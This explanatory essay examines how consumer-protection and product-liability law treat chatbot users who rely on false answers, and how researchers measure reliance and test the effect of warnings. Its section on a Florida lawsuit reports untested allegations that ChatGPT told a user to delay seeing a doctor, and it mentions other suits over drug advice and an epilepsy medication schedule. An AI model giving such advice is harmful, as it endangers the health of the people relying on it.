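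Fine print can correct a misleading impression if consumers will see it before they act. The FTC once accepted that the body of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because the advertisement was for a contest and nobody could enter without reading the text. A notice that users must read and answer before a chatbot will discuss medicines would therefore be more likely to work than grey type under the text box.

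A consumer's failure to check matters little. The FTC asks whether a practice is *likely* to mislead, so it does not have to show that anyone was misled. A seller can break the law by misleading a buyer at first contact, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Under this test, a user's disbelief, like Riehl's of the false summary in Walters, would not excuse a company. The FTC does consider whether consumers can get missing information elsewhere. It is also slower to act over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, because their sellers want repeat business. Chatbots are cheap and people use them constantly, but the tenant can't judge an answer about notice periods by reading it.

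The FTC's test mostly concerns what sellers tell consumers about their products. It fits an advertisement for a chatbot, or a shop's chatbot describing the shop's goods. It is harder to apply to the chatbot's answer to the tenant, because OpenAI was not selling her anything connected with her rent. She also could not sue under the federal provision herself, because only the FTC enforces it.

### Europe's average consumer

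The corresponding figure in European Union law is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts use this figure to decide whether a trader's conduct is unfair under a 2005 directive on commercial practices. The EU's Court of Justice decided a case in November 2024 in which an Italian court had asked, in effect, whether the description was realistic.

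The lender Compass Banca offered customers personal loans together with insurance against unrelated risks. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority thought many customers would believe they had to buy it with the loan. It fined the bank €4.7 million and wanted a seven-day gap between signing the two contracts. The Italian court asked whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, or should also reflect research on how people actually make decisions (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*).

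The Court of Justice avoided the phrase *homo economicus* and kept the old definition, but it held that even a reasonably observant consumer can be subject to cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement). A practice is not unfair just because it might trigger a bias. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a legal commentary that quotes the ruling at length, it must be "duly established" that the particular practice would materially distort a reasonable consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold. The Court did not find the bank's practice unfair in all circumstances and left the final assessment to the Italian judges.

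General research on automation bias would therefore probably not be enough to support a claim about a chatbot. The claimant would need to show that a feature of the particular product, such as a confident tone combined with a faint disclaimer, could change the average consumer's decision. National judges can reach that conclusion without a survey, because the test is expressly not statistical.

The ruling also clarifies that "reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can reasonably be presumed to know, and excludes information specific to the transaction. *Who is the average consumer?* takes this to mean that consumers need not look for material information that the trader has a legal duty to give them. By 2026 a judge might well presume that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, but presuming that a customer knows an airline's chatbot is wrong about refunds would be a much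 larger step.

A truthful disclosure does not always protect the trader. Hinrichs and De Hert cite *Teekanne*, an earlier food-labelling case in which the Court accepted that a correct list of ingredients might not stop pictures on the packaging from misleading shoppers. Reading the list is an easy check, since it is on the same box, but the Court did not assume that the average consumer's circumspection would always keep them from being misled.

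European law nevertheless protects inattentive users less than the FTC does. A practice that misleads only people less careful than average is not unfair, so misleading a substantial minority may not be enough. The 2005 directive softens this rule by judging a practice by its effect on the average member of a group when a trader targets that group, or when its members are foreseeably vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. A user's failure to check counts against the claim to the extent that the average consumer would have checked.

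The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same hypothetical person for a narrower purpose. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use. Anyone who opens the ChatGPT app presumably knows it is an AI, but a customer who gets a message from "Sophie" in a bank's help window might not realize that she is one.

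The more observant the judge takes this person to be, the less the provider has to disclose. Article 50 concerns only what the user is talking to. The tenant already knows she is asking a machine, and she still accepts "thirty days". She would learn less from a notice reading "You are chatting with an AI" than from the existing grey line about mistakes. Article 14, which governs human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions automation bias, but Article 50 has no equivalent and does not require a warning to users that answers may be false.

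### Warnings on products that can injure people

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof that anyone was careless. Courts focus on the product's safety, so they tend to expect manufacturers to design for careless users.

In the United States, these rules are mostly state law. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect "when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". Plaintiffs can also argue that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Foreseeable use includes some misuse. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair manufacturer can't ignore that use.

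A disclaimer complicates the test. If everybody has read that a chatbot can make mistakes, a company could argue that ordinary consumers expect mistakes and that the chatbot is therefore as safe as they expect. Taken to its limit, that argument would let a manufacturer make any product non-defective by printing a severe enough warning on it.

American lawyers have disagreed about how far a warning should protect the seller. The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of case law called Restatements. In a comment in its 1965 text, the institute wrote that a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and that a product is not defective if following the warning would make it safe. Some courts also apply this assumption in the plaintiff's favour. If the seller gave no adequate warning, they presume that the user would have obeyed one.

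The institute took a different view in 1998, writing that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. If a company can reasonably design a danger out, it has to do so. For a chatbot, the argument would then be about whether the company could have made it decline to calculate a drug dose, or send a user with chest pain to a doctor, rather than whether the user read the warning that it "can make mistakes".

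The EU has written the later American view into legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Judges assess this by what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the victim expected.

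Judges must take labelling and instructions into account, but according to recital 31, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". The same recital treats some misuse as part of foreseeable use, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Recital 46 extends foreseeable use to whatever could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Accepting a chatbot's fluent answer without checking it would seem to qualify, if researchers can show that people predictably do it.

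In the European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), the article on defects required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final article mentions only use. The recital still mentions misuse, so courts can interpret the article to include it, but manufacturers have slightly more room to argue otherwise.

The greater obstacle for users is that recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the 1985 rules, a reader was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper's inaccurate health advice about using a plant. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that the article was not a defective product. American judges have ruled similarly. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia whose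 readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms.

A company could argue that a chatbot's false health answer is likewise just words that the user was free to disregard. A claimant could reply that a newspaper is fixed text, whereas a chatbot composes its answer while it runs, and that recital 13 expressly refers to software that causes damage "through its execution". The claimant's reading seems somewhat better, since the recital's examples of excluded information are items such as media files and e-books, but the directive is too new for a court to have settled the question. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion service Character.AI to proceed in 2025, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

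Even a broad reading of the directive would leave out many victims of false answers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the tenant's extra rent or Moffatt's airfare.

### A user who was told not to see a doctor

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida who relied on ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. In the case, now before a California court, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blockage in the arteries of his lungs nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

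The complaint alleges that the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, began in June 2024 by diagnosing dysautonomia, a nervous system disorder (ArentFox Schiff, *AI in Health Care*). When Winters described groin tenderness, the chatbot allegedly called it "not something dangerous" (The Next Web, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*). It also allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

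Other families have brought similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that a student took a mixture of substances ChatGPT had recommended. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

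Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, but his story also shows how the rules on defects and warnings could lead to different results. Under the 1965 American approach, OpenAI could argue that he would have been safe if he had heeded a notice to consult a professional. Under the 1998 approach, a court would ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have built a chatbot that recognised the symptoms as urgent. Asking a chatbot about one's health is also a foreseeable use, so it would be hard to call it misuse.

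If OpenAI were liable, it could still argue that Winters was partly to blame. Most American states let juries divide responsibility between the parties under a rule called comparative fault. If a California jury valued an injury at $100,000 and found the user 30% responsible for not seeing a doctor, the user would receive $70,000. California applies this rule even to product claims that require no proof of carelessness, and even when the user is more than half responsible.

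Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had made a similar argument when it suggested that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". But the statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so a company can still point to a disclaimer and argue that a sensible user would have checked.

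Winters has an unusually good reply, if he can prove his allegations. Medical disclaimers recommend seeing a doctor, and he says ChatGPT told him to postpone doing so. A user can hardly be careless for failing to check an answer when the chatbot told him that checking was unnecessary. OpenAI could respond that a reasonable person whose symptoms worsened for months would have seen a doctor whatever a chatbot said. A jury might accept both points and divide the blame, which it could not do if it had to find his reliance either reasonable or unreasonable.

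The European directive leads to a similar compromise. Under Article 13 of the directive, as corrected in May 2026, courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. But Article 15 forbids providers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. As an example of fault, the recitals describe someone who negligently fails to install a safety update, but they don't mention someone who fails to check an answer. A lapse of concentration might therefore count as foreseeable use when a judge decides whether a chatbot is defective, and as fault when the judge decides how much to award.

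### The rules in order of how much doubt they demand

These rules all demand less of users than the New York rule demands of lawyers, who must review AI output before filing it. The order below runs from the most scepticism expected of users to the least, but it is approximate, particularly in the middle, where much depends on the facts.

| Rule | What the user presumably knows | What a warning achieves | If the user did not check |
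|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to warn, 1965 Restatement | The contents of an adequate warning | Can make the product non-defective, if obeying it would make the product safe | The seller may owe nothing |
| Comparative fault (California; EU directive, Article 13) | What a person of ordinary care would know | Helps to show that the user was careless | The court may reduce compensation; in the EU it may also refuse it |
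| US consumer-expectations test | What ordinary consumers know about the product | May lower expectations; under the 1998 Restatement it does not replace a safer design | The claim can survive if the use was foreseeable |
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Nothing that would favour one part of a company's site over another | Untested in *Moffatt*; could make reliance unreasonable | The claim survives if reliance was reasonable |
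| EU average consumer | General knowledge, but not facts specific to the transaction | Helps if the average consumer would take it in; may not cure a misleading presentation | Counts against the claim only if the average consumer would have checked |
| FTC deception standard | What reasonable members of the audience know | Helps if it is legible, understandable and likely to reach people; fine print often fails | Matters little, since a likelihood of deception is enough |
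| EU product liability, test for a defect | What the public at large may expect about safety | Cannot by itself make a defective product safe | Foreseeable inattention counts as part of normal use |
| AI Act, Article 50 | That an obvious AI is an AI | Identifies the AI, without any warning about accuracy | No consequence |

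## How reliance on a chatbot is measured

Several of these legal rules depend on what people predictably do with a chatbot's answer. Researchers can measure this, but the figure depends heavily on how they design the experiment and which cases they count.

### Answering before and after the AI

Suppose an experimenter asks the tenant how much notice a landlord must give, and she guesses sixty days. The experimenter then shows her a chatbot's answer of thirty and lets her answer again. If she changes to thirty, the chatbot's influence is the obvious explanation. Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system, and they used it to study human advice long before they applied it to AI.

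Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant classified a review, saw the AI's verdict and could then change the answer, with a bonus of 12 cents for every correct decision. Because the researchers had the first answers, they could distinguish people whom the AI had misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used this design for at least part of the work.

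Answer-first experiments differ from ordinary chatbot use, however. Most people ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, and nobody makes them guess before they see the reply. Guessing first may also make people think harder. *Thinking Twice* (2026) proposes it as a way to improve decisions, predicting that people who try a brain teaser alone before getting AI help will do better than people who get the help immediately. If that is right, answer-first experiments will tend to understate how readily ordinary users accept a wrong answer.

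Participants also know that the experimenter is interested in how they respond to the AI. Unlike people who ask ChatGPT about their rent, participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) took a quiz before making their 50 predictions, with questions such as "Can you change your prediction after AI advice?"

### Showing the AI's answer from the start

Experimenters can instead show the AI's answer together with the question, which is closer to ordinary use. But then they can't tell whether a tenant who answers "thirty days" followed the chatbot or already believed that.

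They can partly solve this by having other people do the same task without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people review default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant fails to respond. The study counted an item as overreliance when reviewers with the software followed a wrong recommendation and reviewers without it got the item right. The comparison can show that the software misled reviewers as a group, but not what any particular reviewer would have decided without it.

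### Why one agreement rate is not enough

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept:

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted}=\frac{\text{wrong AI answers accepted}}{\text{wrong AI answers shown}}$$

This measure doesn't require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, so it works with either design. However, it also counts people who already held the wrong view that the AI confirmed. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference between misleading people and confirming their mistakes matters ethically as well as statistically, because it is worse for an AI to lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to agree with a wrong one.

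They therefore set aside the trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer and calculate two rates from the rest. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it with a wrong one. Relative AI reliance is how often people give up a wrong answer when the AI offers the right one.

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept when the AI was wrong}}{\text{right first answers when the AI was wrong}}$$

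$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{wrong first answers when the AI was right}}$$

Suppose Anna classifies 200 hotel reviews, and the AI is wrong about 100 of them and right about the other 100.

| Anna's first answer | AI wrong (100 reviews) | AI right (100 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60: she keeps 36 and switches in 24 | 50: she already agrees with the AI |
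| Wrong | 40: she already agrees with the AI | 50: she switches in 40 and keeps 10 |

Her relative self-reliance is 36/60, or 0.6, and her relative AI reliance is 40/50, or 0.8. She is fairly good at taking correct advice and less good at resisting wrong advice.

A researcher who reported only how often people ended up agreeing with the AI would miss the difference between Anna and another participant, Ben. Assume that neither changes an answer the AI has confirmed. Anna agrees with the AI on 64 of the reviews it got wrong and 90 of those it got right, or 77% overall. Ben gives the same first answers as Anna, but he switches in 44 of the 60 cases where the AI contradicts a right answer and in only 20 of the 50 where it corrects a wrong one. He also agrees with the AI 77% of the time, but his relative self-reliance is 0.27 and his relative AI reliance is 0.4. Both would have got 55% of the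 reviews right alone, but with the AI, Anna gets 63% right and Ben gets 43%.

Another common measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. It is also the same for Anna and Ben, who each switch in 64 of 110 disagreements, or 58%.

A single agreement rate combines how often people take good advice with how often they take bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw which features had influenced the AI, meaning they took more good advice. They also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, meaning they took more bad advice.

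A score that takes correctness into account can also mislead if it pools all the trials, because people who simply follow an AI more often will score higher if the AI is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

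"Overreliance" can refer to different fractions. Anna accepted 64% of the AI's wrong answers. Of her right answers that the AI contradicted, she abandoned 24, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those 24 answers by all 110 initial disagreements, which yields 22%. A lawyer who wanted to show that users are gullible could quote 64% from the same 200 reviews that the company's lawyer used to quote 22%.

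Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Anna's reliance meets this definition because she scored 63% with the AI, compared with 55% on her own and 50% for the AI alone, even though she accepted nearly two-thirds of its errors. The definition would suit a company deciding whether to buy the software, but it is less helpful to a court hearing a case about someone harmed by one of those errors.

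The relative rates also leave out people who did not start with the right answer. The event organiser who asks a chatbot about Mark Walters may know nothing about him beforehand, so relative self-reliance does not count her if she believes the false accusation. It also does not count a tenant who guesses forty-five days, reads "thirty" and replaces one wrong answer with another. When people ask a question because they don't know the answer, the plain share of wrong answers accepted is often the more useful figure, despite its faults.

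### Weight of advice

If the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{initial answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial answer}}$$

A tenant who first guesses fifty days, reads "thirty" and settles on thirty-five has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the chatbot, so the weight is 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, so that ignoring the advice would mean dividing by zero.)

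Researchers have long used this measure. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved their estimates about a third to a half of the way toward the advice, depending on how much reason they had to think the advisor was good.

The average weight a person gives to advice can be misleading. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. The second person is much more vulnerable to an occasional wild error, so the researchers recommend looking at the whole distribution as well as the mean.

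Weight of advice also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. The tenant's score would still be 0.75 if the law did require thirty days. The measure works only with numerical answers, so it can't describe how far somebody moved towards a chatbot's account of a lawsuit.

### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Trust calibration needs a different kind of data, because the researcher has to know how likely people think each answer is to be right. The simplest calibration gap is

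$$\text{calibration gap}=\text{users' average confidence}-\text{share of the model's answers that are right}.$$

If users are 80% confident on average and the chatbot is right 55% of the time, the gap is 25 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence.

Averages can cancel out, however. Suppose a user gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confidence to another 50, of which 80% are right. The average confidence and the overall accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, although the user is badly wrong about both groups. Researchers avoid this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the size of the error in each bin. The result is the expected calibration error:

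$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{conf}$ and $\mathrm{acc}$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The user above is off by 30 points in each bin, so the error is 0.3.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their study, 301 people read language models' answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. They use "calibration gap" in a slightly different sense, to mean the difference between how well people's confidence tracks accuracy and how well the model's internal confidence does. A large gap in this sense means that the model had information about its own reliability that its wording did not convey.

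They also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user can be perfectly calibrated and still lack it. Their measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6.

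In one part of the experiment, the researchers told participants not to look anything up. That restriction is reasonable for studying what people infer from wording alone, but it means the results do not measure how often people would check.

### Planted errors

Experimenters need enough wrong answers to measure how people respond to them. If a chatbot errs once in fifty replies and each participant reads sixteen, there will be only about one error for every three participants. Experimenters therefore write false answers themselves or choose questions the AI gets wrong. They then know exactly what is false and can show every participant the same mistake.

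This makes the AI look worse than it is. The system that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those each participant saw. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who keeps catching mistakes may become warier than someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks. (Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task, so their participants could notice only the errors they caught themselves.)

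It also means that nobody can tell from the results alone how often people accept errors in real use. If people accept 64% of wrong answers and the chatbot is wrong half the time, 32% of all its answers are errors that people accept. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the figure is about 1.3%, assuming people stay equally alert when errors are rare.

Measured reliance also depends on which error the experimenter chooses. Changing "sixty days" to "thirty days" leaves nothing odd for the reader to notice, while an invented statute with an absurd name might make anyone suspicious. Experimenters can avoid this problem by letting the chatbot make its own mistakes, but they then have less control over which errors people see. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes one experiment that used this method, with members of the public and ten medical scenarios.

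The participants and the stakes are often unrepresentative too. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, mostly recruited through online work platforms. Someone who could lose a month of extra rent would presumably have more reason to check the chatbot's answer than someone who could lose a 12-cent bonus.

### Clicks, edits and logs

An answer-first experiment records a person's first and final answers, but not how they got from one to the other. A participant who rejects a false answer may have looked it up or had a hunch. Clicks on sources, follow-up questions and copied text provide some evidence of how the person decided. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate overreliance even when the usual measures show no problem. On that view, the New York lawyer who files a draft unread might be overrelying on the chatbot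 even if every citation happens to be sound.

Such data also suit chatbots better than a record of whether users accepted or rejected an answer. A user may keep the structure of a drafted letter, correct one date and miss a false claim in the last paragraph. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested a tool for questions about scholarly papers, gave people text written by a language model and measured how much of it they changed. A score of 1 means they left it untouched, and lower scores mean more rewriting. But someone who read the text carefully and found nothing wrong would score 1, as would someone who never read it. Someone who polished the style but kept every false claim would score lower and so appear to rely on the text less than either of them.

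Clicks are similarly ambiguous, because a user can open a source without reading it, or verify an answer by phoning the council, which leaves no trace in the chat. A chatbot company's logs cover far more people than any experiment, and those people have real problems to solve. But the logs don't record which answers were false. Unless somebody checks the answers, researchers can measure how often people click on a source but not how often they accept an error.

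*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues for process measures partly because nobody can design a separate outcome test for every use of a chatbot. The drawback is that a behaviour can accompany overreliance without being overreliance. People who copy whole answers may accept more errors, but there is nothing wrong with copying a correct answer.

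### Asking people what they do

Researchers usually have to ask users whether they noticed the warning or hesitated over an answer, because clicks don't record doubt. This makes self-report hard to avoid for the first two of the five steps. The Georgia court also depended on self-report when it accepted Riehl's statement that he had not believed ChatGPT, although his conduct supported him.

Self-report is much weaker evidence of reliance or checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an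 AI label, but relied on it just as much. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more satisfied with an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Answers to questions about checking are especially hard to trust because people know which answer sounds responsible. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) used a 20-item questionnaire in which four items asked students how they evaluate and verify AI output. A student may honestly remember the one time she looked something up and forget the twenty times she didn't. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) recommends adding logged usage data to its own questionnaire because what people report can differ from how they use the models.

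Asking participants how confident they are in a chatbot's answers can also change how much they rely on them. Requesting a rating after every answer keeps reminding participants that the answer might be wrong, which a one-line disclaimer in grey type does not do. Asking only at the end avoids the reminder but relies on memory.

### Putting numbers on the five steps

No single method covers all five steps well, but invented rates show what a full set of measurements would reveal. Suppose that 1,000 people receive the same false answer with a disclaimer beneath it. Of these, 60% notice the disclaimer, half of those doubt the answer, 40% of the doubters check it, and 70% of the checkers find the error. That leaves 600 people, then 300, then 120, then 84:

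$$0.6\times0.5\times0.4\times0.7=0.084$$

So the warning route catches 8.4% of the errors, even if everybody who finds one then refuses to rely on the answer.

If a better warning got all 1,000 people to notice it and the other rates stayed the same, it would catch 14%. If it instead got every doubter to check, with the original 60% noticing, it would catch 21%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the extra people may be less careful at the later steps.

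Even the figure of 84 may overstate the warning's effect, because users can doubt an answer for other reasons. If 200 of the 300 doubters would have doubted the answer without the warning, and the rates at later steps are the same for everyone, the warning accounts for only 28 of the 84 catches.

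## Whether warnings make users doubt an answer

In the invented example, 60% of users noticed the disclaimer and half of those doubted the answer. Researchers have little real evidence to replace either figure. Of the 18 experiments listed in Blanchard and colleagues' review, only two examined skepticism, which the review defines as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Neither tested a general warning, and both measured behaviour, such as disagreeing with the AI or searching for longer, rather than doubt.

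The review found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. When a warning doesn't change reliance, it is often unclear at which step it failed.

Asking people whether a warning influenced them doesn't settle whether it did. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a study by a high-school student, showed 52 people short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer at the top or bottom and others with none. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The averages were between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer and 3.12 for those without. The sample is too small to show much about where to put a disclaimer, but people reported moderate influence even from a disclaimer they never saw, so their ratings are poor evidence of what they noticed.

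Most experimenters avoid the problem by making the warning hard to miss. Their results therefore show the effect a prominent warning can have, which is probably larger than that of grey type under a text box.

### How much a warning reveals about one answer

The grey line under the tenant's chat is a standing notice, which stays the same whatever the chatbot answers. A warning can also describe a problem with one particular answer, such as "I could not open the lease you linked to." The chatbot can also express uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's thirty days."

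Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})=\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}=0.25.$$

An answer without a hedge has about a 5% chance of being wrong. The tenant could use the difference between hedged and unhedged answers to decide which ones to check. A standing notice appears beside every answer, so the chance of error remains 10% whether or not she reads the notice. The notice may still help if she didn't know that chatbots make mistakes, or if it prompts her to compare the answer with what she already knows.

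### Experiments with standing notices

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found some evidence of that second benefit. They asked 419 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the accuracy of answers to general questions, such as what colour the sun looks from space. Each participant saw six true answers, six with a minor hallucination (the sun looks pale violet) and six with a major one (it looks neon green, and space agencies have kept this secret). About half the participants saw a tag with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

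| Answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of the false answers without lowering ratings of the true ones. This is a good result for such a general notice, because critics worry that warnings make people suspicious of everything. But the effects were small. Participants who saw the warning identified 32% of the minor hallucinations, compared with 25% for those who didn't. They also clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they did not like or share those answers measurably less.

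The experiment also gave people unusual encouragement to doubt. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and participants had to rate the accuracy of every one, which the tenant who reads "thirty days" is not asked to do.

Companies often combine disclaimers with confident prose. Another early experiment, presented by Metzger and colleagues at the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared the effects of disclaimers and tone on about 600 people online. Telling them beforehand that a chatbot might be inaccurate had no detectable effect on their trust in it, but an authoritative style increased their trust. People who trusted the chatbot more also found it more persuasive.

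Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) later tested wording closer to what companies use. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, they gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. Some students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

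The title overstates this result. The students were already reluctant to follow ChatGPT, so the warning could do little to increase their reluctance. The data are also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds that a student would switch. Because both diagnoses were plausible, a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The warning made no detectable difference to this sceptical group, but it might affect people who trust chatbots more.

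Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a persistent disclaimer on 400 people solving logic problems and estimating quantities from images. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced overreliance in some versions of the task, but none generally helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Under some conditions, people became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the AI.

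People may also doubt AI in general without doubting the particular claim they are reading, as Spearing, Gile and colleagues found in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). Correcting a misleading article's specific claims afterwards did reduce its influence. A company can't do this in a standing notice because it doesn't know in advance which claims will be false.

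### More explanation produces more doubt

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a longer warning works better. They showed 500 American adults five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the screen. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it. They had to stay on each card for at least five seconds and rate how important it was.

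Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the group that saw only the usual line and 2.73 in the group that also read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. A fuller explanation can therefore reduce the trust people still have after seeing the usual line. The experiment doesn't show whether the line itself has any effect, because every participant saw it.

The participants' comments suggest why the short version has so little effect. Many already knew that chatbots make mistakes. One had not realised "how convincingly it could be presented as facts", and another had thought some of the example answers were fine until they read the card's explanation of the problem. These people needed some idea of what a mistake looks like, but the usual notice only repeated what they knew. Others agreed with the cards but thought the danger applied to other people. One paid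 $20 a month for ChatGPT and suspected that this produced better answers than the examples.

People who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted chatbots most when they saw only the usual warning line, and were also the most certain that they knew when to rely on one. The cards reduced their trust the most. The cards did not make participants overall more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, though they did increase confidence among those who had done well on the quiz.

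*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, published by Tech Policy Press, summarises a review with more encouraging results for explanations given in advance. Brief explanations and reminders reduced how credible people found false AI-written text by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Labels on the content had much less consistent effects, and a badly designed label could backfire. These results favour advance explanations over labels. Chatbot companies could show such an explanation when a user signs up, but these studies don't show whether the effect would last through months of mostly correct answers.

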